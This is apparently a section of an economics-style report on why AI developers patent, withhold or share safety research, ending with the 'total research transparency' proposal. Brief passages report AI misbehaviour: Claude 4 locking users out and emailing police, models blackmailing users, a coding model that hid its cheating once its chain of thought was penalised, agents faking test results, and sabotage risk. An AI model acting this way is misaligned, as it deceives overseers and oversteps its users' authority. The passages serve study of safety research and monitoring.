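A developer that caught a rival copying its method might still decide not to sue. Large technology companies own thousands of patents, and the rival could countersue over one of the developer's other products. Suzanne Michel, then senior patent counsel at Google, called this situation "mutually assured destruction" in 2013. Each company builds a large portfolio mainly to deter others from suing it.

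Calvin and Leung found this strategy throughout the industry, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others patenting AI techniques heavily while publishing research and giving away code. Google and DeepMind said that they held their AI patents defensively. In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, perhaps because they saw such patents as expensive insurance. At the fees Calvin and Leung list, a large company paid $12,600 to keep one US patent in force for its full term, and Google had more than 50,000 active patents.

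Deterrence can fail, as it did in the phone industry. In 2011, when Apple and Google were suing each other, each spent more on patent fights than on research and development. Google also agreed to pay about $12 billion for Motorola, largely for its phone patents.

These findings date from before Anthropic existed, and the balance between today's developers may be different. A young company with few patents has little to retaliate with. OpenAI has since promised to use its patents only defensively, which suggests at least one newer developer still takes the old approach. Retaliation also works only against a company that sells something. A research firm that trained no models could sue developers over a safety method without much fear of a countersuit, although it would still face the other obstacles.

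It is hard to say how many existing patents cover safety methods, partly because a technique such as DeepMind's can serve several purposes. No leading developer appears to have sued another over such a patent. A developer that sued would face legal risk and would have to explain to the public why it wanted a competitor to stop using a method that makes its AI safer. It might also have trouble hiring, since Calvin and Leung report that some AI researchers object to patents on broad techniques.

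### What companies in other industries have said

Economists have asked research managers how well patents work. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 managers in 130 lines of business in the United States. The managers rated several ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used answers collected in 1994 from 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Each laboratory reported the share of its innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective. Both surveys separated new products from new processes (new ways of making things).

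| Protection | Levin and colleagues: products | Levin and colleagues: processes | Cohen and colleagues: products | Cohen and colleagues: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |

The columns for processes matter more here because a training method is a way of making a model. Patents came last of the three for processes in both surveys. A company can hide what happens in its factory more easily than what it sells, just as an AI developer can hide a training run more easily than a finished model. The laboratories in the later survey said they left some inventions unpatented for reasons that included how easily rivals could invent around a patent and how much an application would reveal. Many of those that did patent wanted to block rivals' patents, strengthen their negotiating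 position or avoid being sued, much like the AI developers.

These are managers' opinions from decades ago, and none of the managers worked for a company like OpenAI. But the features that made patents weak for manufacturing processes are at least as pronounced in AI training, so AI developers probably wouldn't rate patents much higher. Still, a laboratory that finds patents effective for a quarter of its new processes has some reason to keep applying for them.

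In *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) go further, arguing that strong patents can reduce innovation. Their model's two main assumptions are that each invention builds on the one before and that different companies try different lines of research, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of companies at work. For example, if two companies each independently have a 50 percent chance of finding the next improvement, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will.

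In this setting, imitation costs the first inventor some profit today but brings in more people to work on the next step. The inventor can then imitate their improvements, and may end up better off than with a patent. A patent owner could in theory get the same benefit by licensing its invention. But it does not know how much a licence is worth to a particular rival, so it may ask too much and prevent the rival's improvement. An earlier version of the paper looked at what happened when American courts extended patent protection to software in the 1980s. If patents encouraged research in the usual way, the companies that patented most should have increased their research relative to sales, but they did not.

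Safety research seems to satisfy both conditions. Anthropic's researchers could look for a remedy for blackmail because earlier work had produced a test for it, and rival developers try different remedies for similar faults. But an inventor gains from imitation only if it can use what its imitators discover, and a rival that copies a published method may keep its own improvements secret. The inventor must also be able to make money from each improvement, which is doubtful for a method that only prevents rare disasters. Bessen and Maskin therefore give a good reason not to strengthen patents on safety methods, but a weaker reason to expect developers to fund those methods without patent protection.

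### Where patents work, and what transparency would change

Patents do work well for some inventions, such as medicines. In the survey by Cohen and colleagues, drug industry laboratories found patents effective for about half of their new products, and makers of medical equipment for slightly more. A patent can identify a drug by its molecule. A rival that changes the molecule may lose the effect and has to run its own clinical trials, and anyone can buy and test the rival's pills. The drug may also sell for decades. Safety methods, by contrast, are usually hard to define precisely and have close substitutes. They leave few traces in the finished product, and better methods may replace them within a year or two.

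Total research transparency would remove one of these disadvantages. If every developer's code and experiments were public, a patent owner could search its rivals' training code for the steps in its claims, which would make infringement much easier to detect and prove. Patents could therefore still give a developer some protection under total transparency. The change would help most with methods that a rival could otherwise copy without anyone knowing.

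But the same openness would make patents harder to get. Anything already public counts against a later application, so patent examiners could cite any developer's experiments to show that an idea was obvious or not new. In most of Europe, an inventor's own publications count too, whereas the United States gives inventors a year after publishing to apply. If experiments became public as they happened, a developer that wanted European patents would have to apply before it knew whether its idea worked. It could file many speculative applications, but it would have little evidence to put in them.

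Transparency would not change the eligibility rules, the delays or the national limits. Easier detection could even make a developer more reluctant to sue, since rivals could also inspect its code for infringements of their patents. Transparency would therefore make patents more useful for a narrow group of methods, mainly those that change the training procedure in a specific way and stay valuable for years. For most other safety methods, the developer would probably lose more from reduced secrecy than it would gain from stronger patents.

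### The cost of a successful patent

Suppose the developer gets its patent, detects the copying and wins in court. If it then refuses to license the method, its rivals' systems stay more dangerous than they need to be. In the earlier example, a method costing 10 was worth 4 to each of five developers and prevented 15 worth of external harm, spread equally over their products. If only the owner uses it, the total benefit falls from 35 to 7, while the cost of developing it is still 10.

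Licensing avoids most of this loss. If the owner charges each rival 3, it collects 12 in addition to its own benefit of 4, for a net gain of 6. Each rival gains 1, and the method prevents all the external harm that it can. But the owner may prefer to keep a feature that wins customers to itself, and would license it only if the fees made up for the customers it would lose.

The incentives are different for a method that protects only against catastrophe. If a disaster at one developer would ruin them all, as in Gan's model, an owner that kept such a method from its rivals would endanger itself. It would want rivals to use the method and might have to offer it for free, because a rival that gets no commercial benefit from it might refuse to pay even a small fee. Patents therefore bring in the least money for the methods that are most important to spread.

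US courts have some power to limit the damage. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), they no longer automatically order infringers to stop. A judge must also weigh the public interest, and could let a rival keep using a patented safety method if it paid the patent holder.

A regulator could create the opposite problem by making a patented method compulsory. Every developer would then need a licence to stay in business, and the patent owner could charge far more than the method was worth to developers before the rule. Telecommunications companies have faced this problem for decades with the patents behind mobile phone networks. Their standards bodies generally ask the owner of an essential patent to promise licences on fair terms before the technology is adopted.

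## How safety techniques spread and what developers keep secret

A developer that can't rely on patents can try to stop rivals from learning its methods, or at least delay them. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, surveyed 100 American companies in other industries and found that rivals generally knew how a new product or process worked within about a year. They learned from employees who changed jobs, conversations among engineers, suppliers, and taking products apart. Knowledge of AI safety methods spreads in similar ways, but AI developers also publish many of their methods.

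### How a method reaches rivals

Safety techniques probably spread mainly through papers and code. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative AI papers that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. These citations suggest that researchers elsewhere read what the companies publish, though they don't prove that rivals used the methods.

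Developers also publish system cards with most new models, which describe how they tested the model and what went wrong. In its 2025 card for Claude 4, for example, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes took drastic action when it had access to a computer, had instructions to take initiative and found its user doing something seriously wrong. It might lock the user out of a system or email journalists and the police. Any rival could read this and test its own models for the same behaviour. System cards usually contain more about results than about training, so rivals learn more about problems than about how to fix them.

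People take knowledge with them when they change employers, as Arrow noted. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than humans, joined Anthropic to do similar work. California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids departing researchers from taking documents or passing on confidential details, but they remember which approaches failed.

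Some knowledge spreads without anyone changing jobs. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), an essay based partly on conversations with people at AI companies, cites a former OpenAI employee who told its author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. The author thinks this may help companies with offices near one another but doubts that it reaches developers in China.

A rival can also learn from the finished model by training its own to imitate the answers, even if it can't tell how the developer trained the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual accuracy. They also became less likely to produce toxic text. A rival can therefore get some of the effect of a safety method without finding out what the method was.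 But it can't be sure that the imitation will behave well in situations the copied answers don't cover, which may be where a safety method matters most.

### How two methods spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) travelled by nearly all of these routes. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the first model to maximise

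(score from the reward model) − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term stops the model from drifting too far from normal language. The developer has to choose β. If β is too low, the model learns to give odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, and if it is too high, training changes the model very little.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and released code. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the 2017 authors, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with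 RLHF to follow instructions. Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant that April and released much of the comparison data. DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a research chatbot, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2, released in July 2023 with a long paper about the training.

Meta's model came out about 18 months after InstructGPT, although the basic method had been public for six years by then. Meta trained one of its reward models partly on data that Anthropic had released publicly, but it also collected more than a million comparisons of its own.

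Unlike a typical safety method, RLHF also made language models far more useful and helped turn them into profitable products. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions it as a case where safety and capabilities are hard to separate. Rivals would have had good reason to copy RLHF even if they had cared nothing about safety, so its history is weak evidence of how quickly they would adopt a method that only prevents harm.

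Chain-of-thought monitoring is a more recent method with less commercial appeal. Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can have another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence that developers can easily ruin this monitoring, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote openly about its intention to do so. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though this means giving up a direct way to improve it.

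A rival can easily copy the practice of keeping a model's chain of thought out of the reward signal, since it only has to leave something out of training. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitoring. By 2026 Anthropic evidently aimed to follow this practice, since it described its accidental exposure of the chain of thought to the reward signal, which Redwood Research had criticised, as a technical error.

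Thus the idea spread between competitors within about a year, partly through their own efforts. Anthropic's mistake also shows that a rival can accept a simple rule and still have trouble following it. A training system has many parts, and a developer who learns the rule from a paper still has to check that none of them passes the chain of thought to the wrong place.

### What a rival still has to supply for itself

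Data is the most obvious thing a paper can leave out. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and published the method but not the contractors' work. A developer also learns a lot from its users. Strauss and colleagues list conversation logs, safety incident reports, training datasets and internal test results among the information only the companies have. A rival that reads about a monitoring system still lacks the examples of misuse that the system's developer collected over several years.

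Settings such as β are also hard to transfer, because the best value for one model may not suit another. Even a developer with the original code may get different results. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra reproduced OpenAI's 2019 work on language models using a different software library. Both libraries had the same standard procedure for updating a model, but they calculated one step slightly differently, which made the updates early in training much larger. A team unaware of the difference could have spent weeks looking for the fault elsewhere.

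Researchers seldom write up all their failed attempts. When Kutasov and colleagues published the failed remedies for blackmail along with the successful one, they also saved other developers the work of testing the failures. In 2019, OpenAI reported that a programming mistake had reversed the sign of the reward during one experiment. The model learned to produce the most offensive text it could while the researchers slept, and nobody noticed until morning. Most mistakes of this kind probably go unpublished, so each developer has to discover them by making them.

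The rival also needs people who can recognise a useful result and apply it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title term for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, absorb it and use it commercially. They argued that companies acquire this ability largely by doing their own research. Collins (1974) described an extreme example in *The TEA Set*, a study of laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser.

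If a company needs its own researchers to use other people's discoveries, more freely available knowledge gives it a stronger reason to employ them. This complicates the argument that spillovers discourage research. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, the effect can be large enough that spillovers increase an industry's total research. They tested the model on data from 1,719 business units, using answers from the survey by Levin and colleagues, and found some support for it. A developer that closed its interpretability team and waited for others to publish would save money at first, but after a few years it might not know which published tools worked or have anyone who could adapt them to its models.

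The chance to copy other developers' safety methods gives a developer much reason to keep a research team only if those methods are difficult to use. Inoculation prompting, for example, needs only a competent engineer to try it. Even a developer that hires safety researchers to keep up with its rivals may direct them towards applying known methods, so the amount of original work could stay too low.

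Copying costs also help the discoverer only by delaying its rivals. In the earlier example, a method was worth 4 to each rival. If each rival had to spend 3 to make it work, its gain would fall to 1, but the discoverer wouldn't receive the other 3. The discoverer would benefit only if the method attracted customers before rivals got it working.

AI is probably making copying faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI help with research. Reproducing a published result is often a well-specified task, because the paper states what the result should be. If rivals get similar help, the delay between publication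 and successful use should shrink. The gap in data would remain, at least where the data comes from real users.

### Why a developer might keep safety research to itself

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a developer's withholding of useful safety research for commercial reasons. It expresses confidence that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

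A reputation as the safest developer is worth money, especially with corporate customers, and it is worth more if rivals can't catch up. Methods that make a product more useful in everyday work are also worth more if rivals don't have them. If a developer finds a reliable way to stop its coding agent from faking test results, publishing the method would help rivals improve their own agents.

Regulation could later make an unpublished method valuable. A developer that already had a good method when a strict safety law came into force could comply sooner than its rivals and take some of their customers. The author also suggests that a developer might hold research back until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. This motive seems weaker, as the author partly concedes in a note, because someone else may publish the same result first. Two groups found inoculation prompting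 at about the same time, so a developer that had withheld it for a year would have got no credit.

A developer may also hide a method that it doesn't use. If it discovered a safety method that halved its models' speed, it might decide not to accept this safety tax. Publishing the method would then invite critics to ask why its own products lacked it.

Publicity can also discourage a developer from disclosing problems. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the author that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for work that described a problem without offering a solution. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the press had treated Anthropic fairly after the company reported that Claude might blackmail people or report them to the authorities. One thought news outlets had punished Anthropic for being open. Another replied that the company had appeared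 to present some of this behaviour as a feature, but others pointed out that the system card had called it concerning.

Stronger patents or payments from rivals would not make a developer that fears embarrassment more willing to disclose its failures, since it would want to hide them even if it had no competitors.

According to the essay, ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a research team under pressure to prepare the next model may not have the time. Developers often want to apply a result to their own models before they explain it to others. A lot of safety work also consists of engineering improvements that are too small to interest journal or conference reviewers, although together they can make a real difference.

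In other cases, publishing safety research could do harm beyond helping attackers. An interpretability result might help competitors make their models more capable, and early findings can cause a false alarm. Published safety research may also end up in the training data of future models. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems misbehaving could become more likely to misbehave itself.

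Safety reasons for withholding research are often impossible to tell from commercial ones, even inside a company. For example, scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that do work too difficult for them to check. One reader of the essay pointed out that this research also helps developers make models more capable. A developer that withholds a result in this field protects its lead and may also slow a dangerous race, so its managers don't have to decide which of the two they care about more.

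### Why a developer might gain from sharing

A developer can gain customers when a rival's model fails at an ordinary task, but a serious safety failure can reduce sales for both. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and win the customer. If ChatGPT blackmails the customer, Anthropic will struggle to prove that Claude never would, because such failures are rare in any model. The customer may then give up on AI altogether. Customers can also recover from a wrong answer by asking another model, but nobody can recover from a catastrophe. On this view, a developer can protect its own sales by giving rivals its safety methods.

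A developer thinking only of its own profit would publish a method if

q × L > A + C

Here q is how much publication lowers the probability of a serious accident at a rival, L is the accident's cost to the publishing developer, A is the profit from keeping the method exclusive, and C is the cost of writing it up. Suppose publication reduces the probability from 3 to 1 percent and the accident would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business. Publishing is then worth $40 million to the developer. It should publish a method that customers would never notice, because A is close to zero. If the method would bring in $100 million in new business, the developer should keep it secret.

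The argument therefore depends on whether customers can see the difference that a method makes. One objection is that they often can. Much practical safety work has gone into deciding which requests a model should refuse, and a customer whose harmless request is refused doesn't care whether the model is unable or unwilling to help. A competitor only has to show its own model answering the same request. For such methods, A is large and the case for sharing disappears. The usual reply is that safety research now deals much more with deception, cheating and loss of control than with refusals. That seems right, but customers can learn to recognise cheating too.

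Developers have very little reason to keep a method secret if it prevents only catastrophes. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* compared the risk to greenhouse gas emissions, because a business that buys from a more dangerous developer bears only a tiny part of the added risk. A customer that cared about everybody's safety should reward a developer for publishing a method as well as for discovering it, because more people would benefit. Earlier in the discussion, the author had argued that everyday and catastrophic problems are hard to separate. An AI agent that secretly uses its customer's computers for its own purposes wastes the customer's money and may also be an early sign of something much worse.

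If this is right, the methods that developers keep secret for commercial reasons are probably mostly those that improve everyday reliability, including some that would also help prevent a catastrophe. Developers are probably more willing to share methods that address only remote dangers, but they also have less reason to look for them. Sharing out of self-interest doesn't solve the funding problem from the earlier sections, because a developer still counts only its own benefit when it decides how much to spend.

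Philosophers of science have studied a similar choice among scientists who compete to make a discovery. Michael Strevens's *Scientific Sharing* (2017) showed that if sharing speeds up every group in the same way, it leaves each group's chance of winning unchanged and makes it more likely that somebody will succeed. The groups would then do better by agreeing to share everything than by sharing nothing. But if sharing helps one group more than another, a leader that expects to lose its advantage will refuse. Knowledge that only prevents accidents probably has little effect on who builds the most capable AI first, so developers could more easily agree to share it than the rest of their research. An agreement would still need to stop developers from relabelling safety methods as capabilities research to avoid sharing them.

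Remco Heesen reached a more optimistic result in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, also from 2017. In Heesen's model, scientists publish intermediate results because they get credit for each one, even though publishing helps their competitors with the next step. This holds only if early steps bring at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as later ones. AI companies earn most of their money at the end, when they sell a product, so the model doesn't fit them well. It fits their employees better. A researcher who publishes can build a reputation that lasts beyond any one job, and a company that banned publication would probably find it harder to recruit. These incentives may explain some of the openness that the companies' commercial interests do not.

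### What developers have done

The number of published papers is a rough measure of openness. Strauss and colleagues found 383 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and 795 from six universities. These made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and an eighth of the universities'. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or made-up facts, compared with 6 percent of the universities'.

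A language model identified the safety papers using a broad definition that included, for example, work on bias. The figures of 4 and 6 percent come from separate keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The study took papers from a public database and from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it didn't search Meta's website in the same way. It also excluded system cards, so it doesn't count new safeguards that a developer disclosed only there.

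A more careful count would still leave out the most important number, which is how much research a company completed but didn't publish. If a developer completes 50 safety studies in one year and publishes 40, then completes 150 the next year and publishes 60, its count rises by half while the share that outsiders can read falls from 80 to 40 percent. Outsiders also can't tell from a count whether the unpublished studies were trivial or contained the best results. Strauss and colleagues read the scarcity of papers on persuasion as a sign that companies neglect the subject, but companies could also be studying it and withholding their findings.

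Accounts from people who have worked at the companies are mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work remained unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival), but warned that less stubborn colleagues might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, who had left the company, recalled resistance to several projects that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers also spoke to the essay's author. The first, in late 2023, described a policy of publishing safety research even at some commercial cost, though the company didn't publish everything. The second said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams often weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing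 it up. These are a few people's impressions, and people who talk openly about their employer may not be typical.

Google DeepMind has introduced more formal limits. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially reluctant to publish papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival systems, including on safety. The limits applied to AI research generally, and the company published a long paper on its approach to the safety of advanced AI that same month. But six months is enough time to train and release a new model. If rivals could copy a method in a week, a six-month embargo would give its discoverer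 most of the lead time it could hope for.

Self-driving car companies also treat safety data as a competitive asset. Outsiders have rarely been able to see what an AI developer withholds, but METR's investigation of Anthropic is a partial exception. For about 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to information it doesn't normally share. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this information, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR wrote a report of around 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on material readers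 couldn't see.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the information was commercially sensitive and might have shown other companies how to develop AI faster, which would have increased the risks that METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

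As far as the public account shows, Anthropic mainly withheld evidence about what was making its models improve so quickly, rather than a method for making them safer, so this was not safety hoarding in the strict sense. But the public needs that evidence to judge how dangerous the situation is. METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early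 warning, which someone with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect.

Developers can show an outside reviewer more than they show the public. Anthropic gave METR both the complete and the redacted drafts of a 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under a broader arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). They can publish their assessments without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. A reviewer with this much access could find out how much useful safety research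 a developer leaves unpublished, but rivals could not copy the methods unless the reviewer or the developer chose to describe them.

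## What total research transparency would make public

A developer that discovers a safety method today can publish it, delay publication or keep it secret. Total research transparency would remove that choice by making nearly all research on the most advanced models public as it happened. The idea is part of Plan A, the scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict.

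### The agreement behind the proposal

In the scenario, the US government decides in the late 2020s that AI is advancing too fast, but fears that China will overtake it if it slows its own companies down. It therefore offers China a deal. The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how. The two governments tell the few companies that can design or make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They use sales records and the enormous power needs of large datacentres to find existing chips, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them. Those chips go to licensed datacentres that both countries' auditors can inspect.

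Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others would keep training models there, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the best human experts. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would follow around 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's authors, summarized Plan A as four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*: buy time, publish the research, spread AI among many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible. He expects the first two to lead to the third, because companies that are behind will catch up if the leaders slow down and publish. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

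### One experiment, from the datacentre to the public

The plan separates two kinds of datacentre. Inference datacentres run finished, approved models for customers. Research datacentres are for training and experiments, and nobody may produce a new model anywhere else. Technology companies would still own and operate them, but several companies' research datacentres would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors would check that each company logged everything it did.

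Suppose a developer in this world looks, as Anthropic did, for a way to stop its models from blackmailing people. One of its researchers sends code to the research datacentre to train a model on conversations about ethical dilemmas. A public database records everything that enters or leaves the datacentre, so anyone can read the code immediately.

The training run then fills two more databases. No human, including the developer's staff, can access the first, which holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the numbers it computes while working), some of the training data and some of the settings. The second holds the rest, including code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. People outside the datacentre can't browse the second database, but they can request material from it.

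An academic might ask for the results of the developer's failed attempts, or have an AI search the database and write a short report on every remedy for blackmail the developer has tried. The report leaves through a channel that carries only about one megabyte a second, and users bid for space on it in a continuous auction. A copy goes into the public database, where every rival can read it for free, so the academic has paid for a small public good.

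The limit on the channel is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. One megabyte is roughly the text of a long novel, so reports and code get through easily. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 23 days to send using the whole channel. A thief would have to outbid everyone else and disguise the weights as something innocent, since every byte that leaves is public. With 1 percent of the channel, the theft would take more than six years. Astral Codex Ten says decades, which would be right for larger models or a smaller share of the traffic.

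The limit would not protect a typical safety method. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice conversations would come to about 12 megabytes, which the channel could carry in 12 seconds. A rival would have to generate its own conversations only if the developer's were in the closed database. The plan keeps "significant fractions" of training data there, so a developer whose method consists mostly of data would care a great deal which fractions were chosen.

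Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", which slightly overstates the plan. It also lets companies withhold the data and settings, along with a small amount of other sensitive information. Private tests and the details of filters that block dangerous requests would be obvious candidates for this last group.

Outsiders could also run their own experiments. Anyone could buy computing time in a research datacentre and get the same access as the developer's researchers. They could experiment on a partly trained model, watch how its error rate falls during training, or ask an AI to analyse the results. Because computing time costs money, a large company could do far more than a university department.

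Customers would keep most of their privacy. Inference datacentres would log conversations about a few dangerous activities, such as building chip-making equipment or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs to the research datacentres for safety researchers to study, along with some ordinary conversations that customers had not chosen to keep off the record. This would give others at least some of what a developer learns from misuse by its own users, which rivals can't get from a paper today.

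### Four options and how much each would leak

The authors compared total research transparency with three alternatives.

| Option | Who sees the research | New training allowed? | Authors' guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; others get edited reports | Yes | About 47% |
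| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is none | No | None given |

Filtered transparency ranges from something like total transparency, if the auditors' reports leave out very little, to something like algorithmic security, if they leave out nearly everything. Its main weakness is that researchers can come and go, and they will take new training methods with them because these are often simple enough to remember. Algorithmic security prevents this by confining the staff, but then the rest of the world has to trust the auditors inside, who can reveal almost nothing.

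The percentages are guesses, which the authors call very rough. They say they are not security experts and invite those experts to make better forecasts. The figure for total transparency is below 100 percent because some progress comes from large improvements in data, which would mostly stay in the datacentre. Safety methods probably leak more than the average algorithm under every option, because many of them are short recipes.

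If the guesses are roughly right, filtered transparency keeps secrets poorly, since almost half of the progress gets out anyway. But the figures don't show how quickly. They count an idea that leaks after two years the same as one that leaks after a day, and that difference matters a great deal to a developer that depends on lead time. The paper calls for forecasts that include the timing. Filtered transparency could leave a developer with a useful head start even if most of its methods eventually leaked, whereas total transparency would leave it with almost none.

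### Why the authors want everyone to see

The main reason given for total transparency is better regulation. Governments under Plan A would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which training methods to ban. At present, the only experts with the latest evidence work for the companies a government would regulate. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since they would gladly report one another's recklessness, but they might all still oppose industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, an academic, a journalist or a judge could check the companies' arguments.

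More people could also do safety research. Most researchers with the right skills work outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models closely, and Plan A would let them. This is probably the biggest benefit for the supply of safety methods, and it doesn't depend on any developer's goodwill, though someone would have to pay the outsiders and their computing bills.

Transparency would also make agreements easier to enforce. A company trying to hide a forbidden training run might outwit a few overworked government auditors. It would have more trouble if thousands of strangers could examine its logs in ways it could not predict. But public access does not guarantee that anyone looks in the right place. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption software, sat in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. AI reviewers would probably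 find such flaws faster today, and rivals would have a commercial reason to look.

The authors' other main concern is concentrated power. If one company or government controls the best AI, it may be able to manipulate elections or ignore the public altogether. Published methods would help others catch up. They would also make it much harder to train a model with a secret loyalty to its maker, because the training would leave a public record. A government would also find it harder to punish a company unfairly, because outsiders could compare its accusations with the company's logs.

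The authors also expect transparency to weaken the race for better algorithms, but admit it could encourage "safety theater". The next section examines these incentives.

### What METR's experience adds

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports the proposal, drawing on its author's experience of trying to assess AI companies without such transparency. The author works at METR and had just led work on the Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

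METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish, so its staff worked out what argument they expected to make and then wrote questions to fit it. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. For example, they asked whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But they couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have raised concerns that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

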